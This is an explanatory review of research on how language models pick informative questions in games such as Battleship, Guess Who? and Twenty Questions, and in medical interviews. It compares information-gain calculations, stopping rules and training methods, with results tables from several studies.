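If an answerer with a 10 percent error rate says that the culprit is left-handed, the probability of each left-handed suspect rises from 12.5 to 22.5 percent, and that of each right-handed suspect falls to 2.5 percent. Later replies can still raise a right-handed suspect's probability. For example, if the questioner repeats the question and hears "no", the two replies cancel and all eight suspects return to 12.5 percent.

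This calculation assumes that errors in the replies are independent, but a spotter who has misread the board will probably repeat the mistake when asked again. After two false replies of "yes", the calculation would put the chance that the culprit is one of the four right-handed suspects at only 1.2 percent, although the second reply added no evidence.

CA-BED discounts contradicted candidates for the same reason. Huang, Zhang and colleagues use a similar update but add a third case. When a question doesn't clearly apply to a candidate, the candidate's probability falls less than if the reply had contradicted it.

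Running every question on a billion boards would take too long, so Grand and colleagues' program keeps a sample of possible boards, each with a weight. It rules out a board only if the board conflicts with a square the captain has uncovered, because the result of a shot is certain.

### Models as spotters

Grand and colleagues gave the 931 human questions to 15 models. When the models replied directly, accuracy ranged from 52.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, barely better than chance, to 92.8 percent for o3, about the same as the human spotters. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored 23 percent because most of its replies broke the required format.

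In another condition, the spotter wrote a short program for each question, which took the full board and the captain's view as inputs and returned true or false. The model then only had to translate the question into code, and the computer inspected the board and did any counting. Together with written reasoning, this raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points, or 13.9 excluding Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o-mini improved most, to 82.8 percent. The reasoning models GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini changed by less than two points, presumably because they could already read the board reliably.

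About 41 percent of the questions were harder because they were vague, ambiguous, or dependent on earlier moves or conversation. For example, "Is it in either row C or E?" makes sense only if the spotter remembers which ship the captain means. Programs and written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73 to 95 percent on straightforward questions and from 60 to 79 percent on harder ones. No model matched the human spotters' 91.9 percent accuracy on the harder questions.

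Translation can also fail without warning. In two of the seven programs that Grand and colleagues print, the code does not match the question. One checks column 5 for a question about row E, and the other never checks the two rows in the question. These may be printing errors, but a mistranslated program would run normally and return a wrong answer.

### Choosing the question, the shot and the moment

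Grand and colleagues then added three strategies to the captain:

1. **Choosing the question.** The model drafts up to ten questions. The system turns each into a program, runs it on the sampled boards to find p, and asks the question with the highest expected gain.
2. **Choosing the shot.** The program adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship on each square, and fires at the square with the highest total.
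3. **Deciding whether to ask or fire.** The program compares the best chance of a hit now with the best chance it expects after a reply. It multiplies the second figure by 0.95, a small preference for acting sooner, and asks only if the result is still higher.

Suppose that exactly one of two squares contains part of a ship, and each is equally likely. Firing now has a 50 percent chance of a hit. If the captain first asks a spotter who is wrong 10 percent of the time, firing at the likelier square then has a 90 percent chance of a hit. Multiplying this by 0.95 gives 85.5 percent, which is still more than 50 percent, so the captain asks before firing.

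The captain could then ask the same question again. If the second reply agrees with the first, the chance rises to 98.8 percent, and if it disagrees, the chance falls back to 50 percent. The average is still 90 percent, so the captain fires instead of asking again. The second question would have provided 0.21 bits of information without improving the shot.

### Better questions and better aim

Each version of the captain played 54 games, always with GPT-5 as the spotter. The *targeting score* combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect game scores 1. The program assumed a 10 percent error rate, so no question could have an expected gain above 0.53 bits. A question counts as useless if its expected gain is zero.

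| Captain | Targeting score | Gain per question | Useless questions | Questions | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 0.35 bit | 2.8% | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| Program that only fires | 0.614 | – | – | 0 | 28.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.24 bit | 18.5% | 14.9 | 30.4 |
| – with chosen questions | 0.393 | 0.47 bit | 0.2% | 14.8 | 29.4 |
| – with chosen shots | 0.685 | 0.27 bit | 14.6% | 14.3 | 24.9 |
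| – with both | 0.741 | 0.48 bit | 0.1% | 13.9 | 21.7 |
| – with all three strategies | 0.764 | 0.49 bit | 0% | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.30 bit | 14.6% | 14.1 | 36.6 |
| – with all three strategies | 0.782 | 0.51 bit | 0% | 15.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.47 bit | 0.2% | 8.0 | 22.8 |
| – with chosen questions and shots | 0.722 | 0.50 bit | 0% | 7.2 | 22.4 |

Choosing questions by information gain added 0.227 bits per question for Llama-4-Scout, a small model from 2025, and brought it to 88 percent of the maximum. It also cut the share of GPT-4o's questions that were useless from 14.6 to 1.2 percent. Some improvement was inevitable because the program picks questions by the same measure used in the table.

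The better questions hardly improved play. With chosen questions, Llama-4-Scout gathered about 7 bits of information per game, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5 without any help, but it aimed worse, with a targeting score of 0.393 to GPT-5's 0.716. Robert Hawkins, a linguist at Stanford University who was not involved, draws a related conclusion in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026), saying that the bottleneck is "the pragmatic reasoning needed to make the most of their answers".

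Having the program choose the shots had a much larger effect, because it then used the replies on the model's behalf. But much of this benefit did not depend on asking questions. A program that asks nothing and always fires at the square most likely to contain a ship scored 0.614, about the same as the human captains. Firing this way accounts for 0.25 of Llama-4-Scout's total improvement of 0.40.

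Comparing the other versions with this program better shows how much the questions helped. The program needed 28.8 shots per game. Adding Llama-4-Scout's own questions saved 3.9 shots, choosing better questions saved another 3.3, and deciding when to ask saved another 0.7.

The third strategy also changed when the captains asked questions. Without it, Llama-4-Scout tended to use up all its questions at the start, but with it, the model spread them over the game, as people and GPT-5 did. The strategy also raised GPT-4o's number of questions from 11.6 to 15.0, so that model's small gain may come from asking more questions rather than from better timing.

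Grand and colleagues also compared captains' games on the same board, where the winner was the captain that sank all the ships in fewer shots. Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent with all three strategies. It reached 11 percent with only the strategy for choosing questions and 62 percent with only the one for choosing shots. The improved model also beat GPT-5 in 67 percent of comparisons, at about 1 percent of GPT-5's cost.

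These comparisons somewhat favor the models. Human captains relied on human spotters, while every model had GPT-5 as its spotter. The human players were also ordinary recruits, and Valerio Pepe, one of the study's lead authors, told MIT EECS that expert players are still hard for any model to beat.

### The same strategies in Guess Who?

In the board game *Guess Who?*, players identify a character from features such as hats, hair and glasses. Grand and colleagues used 100 characters and allowed the captain eight yes/no questions and one guess. The best policy was to use all eight questions, so the captain did not have to decide when to act. GPT-5 again answered the questions.

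| Strategy | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Chosen questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Chosen guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Better questions helped more here than in Battleship, perhaps because the model had only one guess to get right. Each result comes from 60 games, so the effects of the separate strategies are uncertain, but the combined gains of 42 and 28 points are too large to be due to chance.

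GPT-5's error rate was probably far below the 10 percent that the program assumed in Battleship. At 10 percent, all eight replies would be correct in only 43 percent of games. The eight replies together would provide at most 4.2 bits of information, but identifying one character among 100 takes 6.6 bits. GPT-4o could hardly have won 90 percent of its games with that error rate.

### The price of a question

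In Battleship, the captain can ask up to 15 questions without penalty, and only shots count towards the result. The improved Llama-4-Scout asked nearly twice as many questions as GPT-5. If each question used up a turn, as a shot does, Llama-4-Scout would need 36.0 turns per game and GPT-5 would need 30.8. The program that only fires would beat both with 28.8. The captains might have asked fewer questions under that rule, but the scores in the table can't show how well they would have done.

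Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, put a price on each question. Their method estimates how much a reply would improve the final decision, subtracts the cost of asking, and stops when no question has a positive result:

net value = expected value of acting after the reply − value of acting now − cost

As shown earlier, with eight suspects and one guess, asking either whether the culprit is left-handed or whether the culprit is Anna raises the chance of a correct guess from 12.5 to 25 percent. Either question therefore adds an expected 0.125 points if a correct guess earns 1 point, and 1.25 points if it earns 10. If each question deducts 0.5 points, the questioner should ask only when a correct guess earns 10 points.

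Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and online shopping. They compared it with rules such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reports a certain level of confidence, and tuned these separately for each task and cost. Their method matched or beat the best of these rules in 18 of 20 conditions.

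In a game that combined animals worth 1 point with diseases worth 10, Gemini-2.5-Flash did worst when the penalty for asking was high. It scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative, but −0.96 with a penalty of 0.20, while never asking scored 0. A questioner with accurate beliefs should not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. The model therefore probably overestimated how much the replies would help. Its stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes matter more.

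The method can also stop asking questions too soon because it looks only one question ahead. In the example with two squares, a second question has no value by itself, because no single reply would lead to a better shot. But two more questions could be worth asking together, since two replies that contradict the first would change the captain's target.

### From boards to open requests

The Battleship method needs a program that can generate boards that fit everything the captain has seen and run a question on each board to find the true answer. The game makes both easy. *Guess Who?* relaxes the second requirement, because a model reads the character descriptions and judges which ones fit, but the list of characters is still complete.

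Few practical tasks come with such a list. In the Scientific American article *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*, Yuanqi Du, who works on AI for chemistry and was not involved in the study, said that understanding the whole space of hypotheses is the hardest part. Grand and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to generate the possible states of the world, perhaps as code, but they did not test this.

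*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) also uses exact calculation, in a test where each decision is an optimisation problem, such as finding the best plan under certain limits. A solver, a program that finds the best solution to such problems, calculates how much each missing fact could change the decision. The researchers can then score questions without relying on anyone's judgement, and compare the model's plan with one made from complete information.

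For open requests, the language model has to supply the candidates. Echarghaoui and colleagues describe each candidate by several features and begin by treating these features as independent, which lets a program calculate the probability of every combination. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several full descriptions of what the user might want. The model rates how well each description fits the conversation and predicts how a user who wanted that would answer each question. It also estimates how well the best action after each answer would satisfy the user. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

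On household tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions on these tasks satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The method also did about 6 points better than always asking. This is some evidence that the decision rule works without a list of boards. However, another language model played the user, and a real person's wishes may be harder to guess.

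Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider what happens if the user can correct a mistake. If corrections are easy, acting first can be better than asking, because the user's reaction to a wrong answer also reveals what they wanted. In a version of their question-answering task that allowed corrections, the method often assigned no benefit to asking first. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

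Another way to avoid hand-built calculations is to train a model to imitate them. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on questions and beliefs generated by a program that calculates information gain. Its success rate at identifying hidden electronic circuits rose from 0 to 93 percent, and it also improved greatly at guessing words and recommending films. But all three tasks fully specified the possible hidden facts, questions and replies. When the researchers left one task out of training, little of the skill carried over to it.

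## Models that reason or are trained to ask better questions

BED-LLM calculates information gain before every question, which in one rerun took about 40 minutes per game. A model that could pick good questions by itself would be much faster. Researchers have tried to get models to do this by letting them reason in writing before they ask, and by training them on questions that score well.

### Guessing one of forty cities

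Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, used a game called Guess My City to test the effect of reasoning. The target is one of the world's 40 most populous cities, so the questioner starts with 5.32 bits of uncertainty. It can ask up to 30 yes/no questions and wins by naming the city in one of them. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, answers the questions. It also acts as a tracker, removing cities from a list of candidates as the answers rule them out. The researchers measured the information gained by how much this list shrank.

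In one condition, the questioner has access to the tracker's list. In the other, it has only the conversation and isn't told which 40 cities are possible. Each row of the table covers 120 games per condition, three for each city.

| Questioner | Reasoning | Without list: won | Questions | Bits gathered | With list: won | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 81% | 18.7 | 5.21 | 100% | 9.3 |
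| Qwen3-8B | No | 8% | 29.6 | 4.95 | 77% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 94% | 15.8 | 5.32 | 100% | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 10% | 29.1 | 3.81 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 93% | 14.9 | 5.11 | 100% | 7.1 |

Without the list, both Qwen models nearly always lost unless they could reason. But Llama-3.1-8B won 81 percent of its games without reasoning, so reasoning is not essential to the game.

### Nearly all the information and few wins

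Without reasoning or the list, Qwen3-8B gathered 4.95 of the 5.32 bits but won only 8 percent of its games. An average of 0.37 bits remained at the end. A game that ends with two or more cities on the tracker's list has at least 1 bit left, so at most 37 percent of games can have ended that way. At least 63 percent ended with one city on the list, so the model lost more than half of all its games with only one city left.

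One reason is that the questioner couldn't see the list of candidates. Suppose the replies place the city in Peru, and Lima is the only Peruvian city among the 40. The tracker then has one candidate left, but the questioner still has to consider every city in Peru. When Qwen3-8B could see the list, it won 77 percent of its games without reasoning, although it gathered slightly less information (4.80 bits). That is still modest, because naming 30 of the 40 cities one after another would win 75 percent.

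The hidden list can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B couldn't see it either. Llama-3.1-8B gathered only 0.26 bits more than Qwen3-8B but won ten times as often. Qwen3-8B probably kept asking about features when it should have named a city. The instruction to avoid questions that reveal the target may have encouraged this, even though naming the target was the only way to win. A model that reasons is more likely to notice that this rule can't apply to the final guess.

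The 4.95-bit figure may also be too high. The tracker is a small model, and if it removes the hidden city by mistake, the score still counts the removal as information.

Pedrozo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain more information per question, but this measure depends heavily on when a game ends. Every lost game lasts 30 turns, so the average for a lost game can't exceed 5.32 bits / 30, or about 0.18 bits per question, however good the early questions were. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.17 bits without reasoning and 0.41 with it, but much of that increase could come from naming the city sooner.

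The comparison is fairer in games that both versions of a model always won. With the list visible, Qwen3-30B needed 8.0 questions without reasoning and 7.1 with it, while a perfect questioner would average about 5.8. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the two versions are separately trained models.

### Questions the models considered and rejected

The written reasoning also shows which questions a model considered before choosing one. Pedrozo and colleagues used another model to extract these questions and calculated what each would have gained. Without the list, Qwen3-8B considered about ten questions per turn and chose the best 19 percent of the time. Qwen3-30B considered about eight and chose the best 25 percent of the time. Both rates are roughly twice the rate expected from random choice.

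The questions they chose gained an average of 0.41 and 0.43 bits, while the best ones they considered would have gained 0.94 and 0.88. BED-LLM similarly found that models write good questions but often fail to recognise the best one.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, however, because it uses realised gain. A rejected question can look best because it happened to name the right city. With the list visible, the best questions that Qwen3-30B considered would have gained an average of 1.40 bits, but no yes/no question has an expected gain above 1 bit. Calculating the expected gain of each question would remove the effect of luck.

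Reasoning can also make a questioner worse. Kriz and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of Gemma-4-E4B in Twenty Questions on animals, plants, celebrities and countries. They limited each turn to 1,024 tokens and counted invalid games as losses, so the drop may come partly from reasoning that hit the token limit.

### Scoring open questions without a list

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure information without the list of names that Guess My City narrows down. The questioner has 50 turns to name a hidden everyday object and can ask almost anything about it, such as "What is it made of?" A separate model blocks questions that would reveal the answer, such as "What is the object?"

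Their main score follows beliefs about the object's properties instead of the object itself:

1. A model reads each question and reply and lists the properties they suggest, with a strength for each. "It's shiny and metallic" might give metal 0.9, steel 0.7 and aluminium 0.6.
2. A program multiplies the weight of each listed property by e raised to its strength. A new property starts with that factor as its weight.
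3. The program rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. The score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

With b for the old weight of a property and b′ for the new one, the score is

score = Σ b′ · ln(b′ / b)

A second score uses ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts such as "a knife is used for cutting". A program matches each reply to similar concepts in the database and keeps only the objects linked to at least one of them. The information gain is how much this reduces log₂ of the number of remaining objects.

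Hutson and colleagues ran 858 games in each condition, one for every object. The expected game was 43 percent shorter when the main score was one standard deviation higher, and 19 percent shorter for the same difference in the ConceptNet score.

These figures don't show that better questions shortened the games, because an easy object may produce both revealing replies and a quick win. The main score also mainly rewards replies that introduce new properties, whether or not they narrow down the object. A new property has a previous weight of zero, which the program replaces with a trillionth to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, a reply that gives a new property a tenth of the total weight scores about 2.4, while one that shifts two existing properties from equal weights to 70 and 30 percent scores only 0.08.

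The score also automatically favours short games. All the properties in the first reply are new, so that reply scores about 26. If every later reply scores 2.4, a five-question game averages 7.1 per question and a 20-question game averages 3.6, although the later questions are equally good. Unless the researchers corrected for this, it could account for much of the link between the score and game length.

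### Simple rules for better questions

The same study has stronger evidence that a simple instruction can improve questions. Llama-3.3-70B found 39 percent of the objects under the ordinary rules. It tended to ask long runs of similar questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. When Hutson and colleagues prohibited two questions of the same type in a row, its success rate rose to 80 percent, and the average length of its successful games fell from 23.3 questions to 12.6.

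A different rule required the model to ask open questions except when naming an object. This raised success to 97 percent and shortened successful games to 8.3 questions. GPT-4o improved from 64 to 99 percent under the same rule. Part of the gain comes from the replies, because the answer to "What is it used for?" can give far more information than a yes or no and may almost name the object. Under the ordinary rules, only 6 percent of Llama's questions were open.

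The ban on repeated question types is better evidence of an improved strategy because it did not require a more informative format. It also did not involve calculating information gain, although another model had to classify each question and enforce the rule.

### Learning to prefer the more informative question

Training can teach a model a good questioning strategy, so that it doesn't need a checker. In an early attempt, Mazzaccara and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B to prefer the better of its own questions. They used the model's yes/no marks in the eight-candidate games described earlier to form 55,000 pairs of questions for preference training. Each pair had one question that split the candidates evenly and one that gained less than 0.8 bits of information.

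They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitated dialogues whose questions split the candidates evenly. The table gives results on new games with eight candidates. The last two columns cover only successful games.

| Candidates | Method | Success | Questions | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar categories | Untrained | 56.7% | 7.1 | 0.34 bit |
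| | Imitation | 46.6% | 4.6 | 0.41 bit |
| | Preference | 68.9% | 5.2 | 0.45 bit |
| Things from new categories | Untrained | 51.1% | 7.5 | 0.29 bit |
| | Imitation | 42.2% | 5.4 | 0.31 bit |
| | Preference | 61.1% | 5.2 | 0.40 bit |
| Celebrities | Untrained | 71.1% | 7.6 | 0.35 bit |
| | Imitation | 46.7% | 5.5 | 0.39 bit |
| | Preference | 72.2% | 5.1 | 0.47 bit |

Preference training made the questions more informative on all three sets, but success barely changed for celebrities. Imitation also made the questions more informative, but it lowered success on every set.

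The preference-trained model still played poorly. Naming the eight candidates one by one would win every game in an average of 4.5 questions, but the model averaged more than that even in the games it won.

### Learning to predict a person's answers

An estimate of a question's information gain can only be as accurate as the forecasts of the replies. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make those forecasts rather than to write questions. This approach suits targets such as a student's ability or a voter's opinions, which nobody can write down as a list of candidates.

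The method assumes that someone who could see all of a student's future answers would have nothing more to learn about that student's ability. It can therefore measure uncertainty about the student as uncertainty about those answers. The researchers train the model on question-and-answer records from many past students to predict each answer from the earlier ones. They shuffle the questions because they assume that order doesn't affect the answers.

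For a new student, the program uses the model to simulate possible replies to each available question. It estimates how much each reply would reduce uncertainty about the student's other answers, then asks the question with the largest expected reduction. For example, a student might fail to divide 3.9 litres equally among 13 friends. The program can follow up with one division problem in whole numbers and another problem with decimals, and find that only the decimals are difficult for the student.

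Wang and colleagues report that the method did better than the alternatives in Twenty Questions, opinion polls and student assessment. However, it needs a calculation at every turn and a large collection of past answers to similar questions.

### Moving the calculation into training

Three methods from 2026 try to avoid calculating information gain during the game. They calculate it during training instead and teach the model to ask questions that score well. Researchers call this *amortising* the computation, because the methods do it once in advance and not again for every question.

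The first two methods use *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward. From the same point in a game, the model tries eight different questions. A program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to ask those that scored above the group's average.

### Rewards from the model's own beliefs

Hartmann and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 targets from 20 categories. They calculated the information reward as in BED-LLM, using candidates and predicted replies generated by the model being trained. They added a second reward, counted over three turns, of 5 points for a correct guess and minus 1 point for any other question. They used only this second reward in the first half of training because the untrained model rarely named a specific candidate.

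The 7-billion-parameter version more than doubled its success rate on animals and plants, two categories left out of training. The 14-billion-parameter version improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models outperformed BED-LLM on animals at both sizes but not on plants.

The smaller model's gains may come from guessing more often. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model named specific candidates earlier and more often, and it could win the game only by naming the target. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work.

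Kriz and colleagues trained Gemma-4-E4B with the information reward but without the reward for winning. Without reasoning, the trained model did no better than the untrained one. This suggests that the reward for winning contributed much of the original gain, although this result comes from a different model. Letting the trained model reason before each question did help.

### Rewards from a stronger model's knowledge

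A weak questioner may forecast poorly, so rewards based on its own beliefs can reinforce the wrong behavior. Kriz and colleagues therefore calculated rewards from a fixed list of 200 animals, using GPT-5 to estimate how likely each reply was for each animal. They trained Gemma-4-E4B to reason before asking a question, and rewarded the reasoning and the question together.

They rewarded expected gain because rewarding realised gain also rewards luck. Expected gain led to a higher success rate on animals, at 43.3 percent compared with 34.0 percent for realised gain, but a lower one on celebrities, at 17.3 percent compared with 23.3 percent.

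The trained model found more targets than the untrained one in all four categories, whether or not the untrained model reasoned. It also did better than BED-LLM in most categories. Training without reasoning improved results on animals but worsened them on plants. Reasoning had worsened the original Gemma model's results, so the benefit seems to depend on training the model to reason about questions.

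The animal test somewhat favours the method. Its hidden animals had never been targets in training, but they were on the list of 200 used to calculate rewards, so the model had learned to ask questions that separated them from other animals. The tests with plants, celebrities and countries are fairer.

### Imitating a program that calculates beliefs

The third method, in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, uses imitation instead of rewards. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy their information-gain program on three kinds of puzzle:

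- **Circuits.** Three hidden circuits each take three binary inputs. The questioner tests 18 of the 24 combinations of circuit and input, and must work out the rest.
- **Films.** A simulated user has hidden preferences. After ten comparisons between pairs of films, the questioner recommends one of 40 others.
- **Words.** The questioner guesses a five-letter word from a list of 40, and learns after each guess which letters are right.

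One version of the model copied only the program's questions and final answers. Another also wrote down the program's beliefs before each action, such as the list of words still possible.

| Task | Untrained | Copies questions | Also writes beliefs | The program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all three correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Films: best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
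| Words: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The untrained model's problem with words resembles Qwen3-8B's problem with cities. In 80 percent of games, the untrained model's first three guesses or fewer gave enough information to identify the word, but it failed to find the word within 40 attempts in three quarters of the games. It repeated guesses so often that it averaged 32 attempts, whereas naming the 40 words in order would take 20.5 on average.

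Writing down beliefs helped most in the word and film tasks because the model must do a further calculation to get from the replies to the answer. In the film task, the model that copied only questions recommended the best film 8.5 percent of the time, but its questions had gathered enough information for an ideal reader to do so 30.5 percent of the time. In the circuit task, written beliefs added little because the replies already contain most of the answer.

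The quality of the training questions also mattered. The model that copied only the program's questions solved 92 percent of the circuits, but only 50 percent when the program asked random questions during training. It solved none when its teacher was a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, the predecessor of Llama-3.3. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are unreliable.

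### Cost compared with BED-LLM

| | Hartmann and colleagues | Kriz and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Information gain from the model's own beliefs, plus a reward for winning | Information gain from a fixed list and GPT-5's forecasts | Questions and beliefs from a program |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Tasks | Twenty Questions | Twenty Questions | Circuits, films and words |
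| Against plain prompting | More than doubled success at 7B; gained 2–4 points at 14B | Better in all four categories | Much better on all three tasks |
| Against BED-LLM | Better in two of four comparisons | Better in most categories | Not tested |
| Work per turn | One short question, as for the untrained model | Reasoning and a question, about 2 seconds | A question, usually with written beliefs, about 1 second for circuits and 11 for films |
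| BED-LLM's time per game | 25–36 times as long | 61 times as long | Not tested |

The times per turn are approximate, and the groups used different equipment and tasks. Kriz and colleagues' figure assumes a game of 20 questions, in which BED-LLM would take about two minutes per question.

The first two methods are faster than BED-LLM once training is complete. It is still unknown whether they would also beat it with a stronger questioner. Because training itself takes computation, someone who wants to play only a few games would do better to run BED-LLM's calculation each time.

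The program that Llama imitated takes 0.25 seconds for a circuit game, 3.3 seconds for a film game and less than 0.7 seconds for a word game on an ordinary processor. The trained model takes 26 to 120 seconds on a specialised chip and does worse on all three. Copying the program is therefore useful mainly if the model can apply what it learned to tasks that have no such program.

### New categories of the same game

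The best evidence of general skill comes from Twenty Questions. Training on animals improved Gemma-4-E4B's results on plants, celebrities and countries, and Qwen2.5 improved on two categories that weren't in its training. But the rules and yes/no format stayed the same, and both models could use information about the new subjects that they had learned before this training.

Even within this game, the choice of training examples makes a large difference. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals. Asking "Is it a mammal?" during training gave the second model no information, although it is a good question when the target could be any animal. The mammal-trained model identified 16.7 percent of the animals in the main test, while the model trained on varied animals identified 41.3 percent. The mammal-trained model did worse even when the target was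 a mammal. Increasing the varied list from 100 to 200 animals raised the success rate on plants from 28.0 to 40.7 percent.

### From guessing games to medical interviews

A medical interview is a harder test because the questions are open and the patient's record may not contain the answer. Hartmann and colleagues tested their trained models on the MediQ cases without giving them any medical training. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, or about a dozen more correct answers if they used MediQ's main set of 1,272 cases. The larger model's rose from 54.1 to 54.2 percent. The smaller model also gave fewer wrong answers when it stopped asking questions on its own, but the larger one gave slightly more.

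Kriz and colleagues found larger gains on MediQ with a separate model from the one trained on animals. They trained it on guessing games about diseases from dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology, taking the disease names from MediQ's own answer options. The model then asked patients five questions, and GPT-5 made every diagnosis from the replies, so only the questions differed, as in *ALFA*.

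Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 percent on 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the dermatology training list, and from 84.8 to 90.2 percent on 92 cases from specialties outside the training. These gains are four and five cases, so they could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 also gave the correct diagnosis a higher average probability after the trained model's questions, which is somewhat better evidence because it doesn't depend on a few cases changing from wrong to right.

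The experiment suggests that practice with yes/no games about diseases can help a model ask patients open questions, but it doesn't show that practice with games about animals would. Having GPT-5 diagnose the patients from the opening information alone would show how much each set of questions contributed.

### Tasks left out of training

Li and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training a model on two of their three puzzles and then giving it the third. They used the same outer format for every task so that an unfamiliar action format would not cause the model to fail.

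| Task left out | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all three correct | 0% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Films: best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
| Words: average attempts | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

The models still performed well on the two puzzles they had trained on, but the training didn't carry over usefully to other puzzles. Their questions about circuits got worse. The replies gave enough information to identify the circuits in 5 percent of games, compared with 46 percent for the untrained model. The trained model also repeated many of its questions once a game ran longer than those it had trained on.

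A model might understand which questions are informative and still fail to play an unfamiliar game, so the researchers ran an easier test in which the model only had to choose the most informative of eight possible questions. They trained it on two puzzles and tested it on the third. It did no better than the untrained model when tested on films or words, and did worse on circuits. On circuits, it favoured inputs with many ones, a preference that may have suited the other puzzles but was unrelated to information gain on this one.

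Other studies have reported wider transfer. Li and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2025), who trained models to copy a Bayesian program's predictions and found improvements in new recommendation and shopping tasks, though the models did not have to choose their own questions. Hartmann and colleagues report that Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found transfer across a group of simple decision tasks, and that Auzina and colleagues (2026) found transfer from guessing games to customer service and personalisation.

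Guess My City provides a small independent check on the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Tajwar and colleagues trained on a collection of language games. Without the list of cities, the trained model won 78 percent of its games, compared with 81 percent for the original model, even though it gained slightly more information per question (0.40 bits instead of 0.35).

These results are compatible if the models mostly transfer habits, such as asking about broad features first and making a guess in time. Those habits help with another category of Twenty Questions and perhaps with a customer's complaint, but they help little with a logic circuit. Li and colleagues' models also learned from only two puzzles at a time, which may be too few to learn what makes a question informative beyond those puzzles. Training on dozens of different tasks and testing on others would show whether more variety improves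 transfer.

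## Knowing what is missing, when to stop and how to use the answers

A final score can't show whether a questioner gathered the facts it needed. In Guess My City, Qwen3-8B collected nearly all the information and still lost most of its games, while on the MediQ cases a newer model got more than half the answers right without asking anything. To tell whether a model gathered the facts or guessed, a researcher has to know exactly which facts would settle the problem, which is possible when explicit rules connect the facts to the answer.

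### One missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems of this kind with a single fact missing. For example, suppose three rules hold for Alice. If she is smart, she is jittery. If she is jittery and worried, she is pleasant. If she is pleasant, she is worried. The model is told that Alice is smart and has to say whether she is pleasant. It can't tell without knowing whether she is worried. If she is, she must be pleasant, because she is also jittery, and if she isn't, she can't be pleasant.

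The model picks its question from a list of the problem's variables, or chooses to ask nothing. The logic problems average 38 variables, the planning problems 46, and the school mathematics problems three or four. In the planning problems, the task is to rearrange blocks in the fewest moves without knowing where all of them are. The table shows how often models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly with a plain prompt.

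| Questioner | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in equations | Mathematics in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search program, ten steps deep | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The models nearly always found the missing quantity in short mathematics problems but usually failed on logic and planning problems. The search program, which explores a problem step by step, solved almost all the problems, so the right choice could be found.

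Li and colleagues also checked whether the models failed at choosing questions or at the reasoning itself, by scoring each model only on the problems it could solve once it had the missing fact. In planning, Gemini's accuracy at choosing questions rose from 47 to 54 percent, so it still chose wrongly in nearly half of the problems it could solve. In logic, accuracy did not change, but the check was too weak to show much. The answer to a logic problem is either true or false, and a problem counted as solvable if the model got any one of its completed versions right. All 1,150 problems met that standard for Gemini and GPT-4o, so their scores could not have changed.

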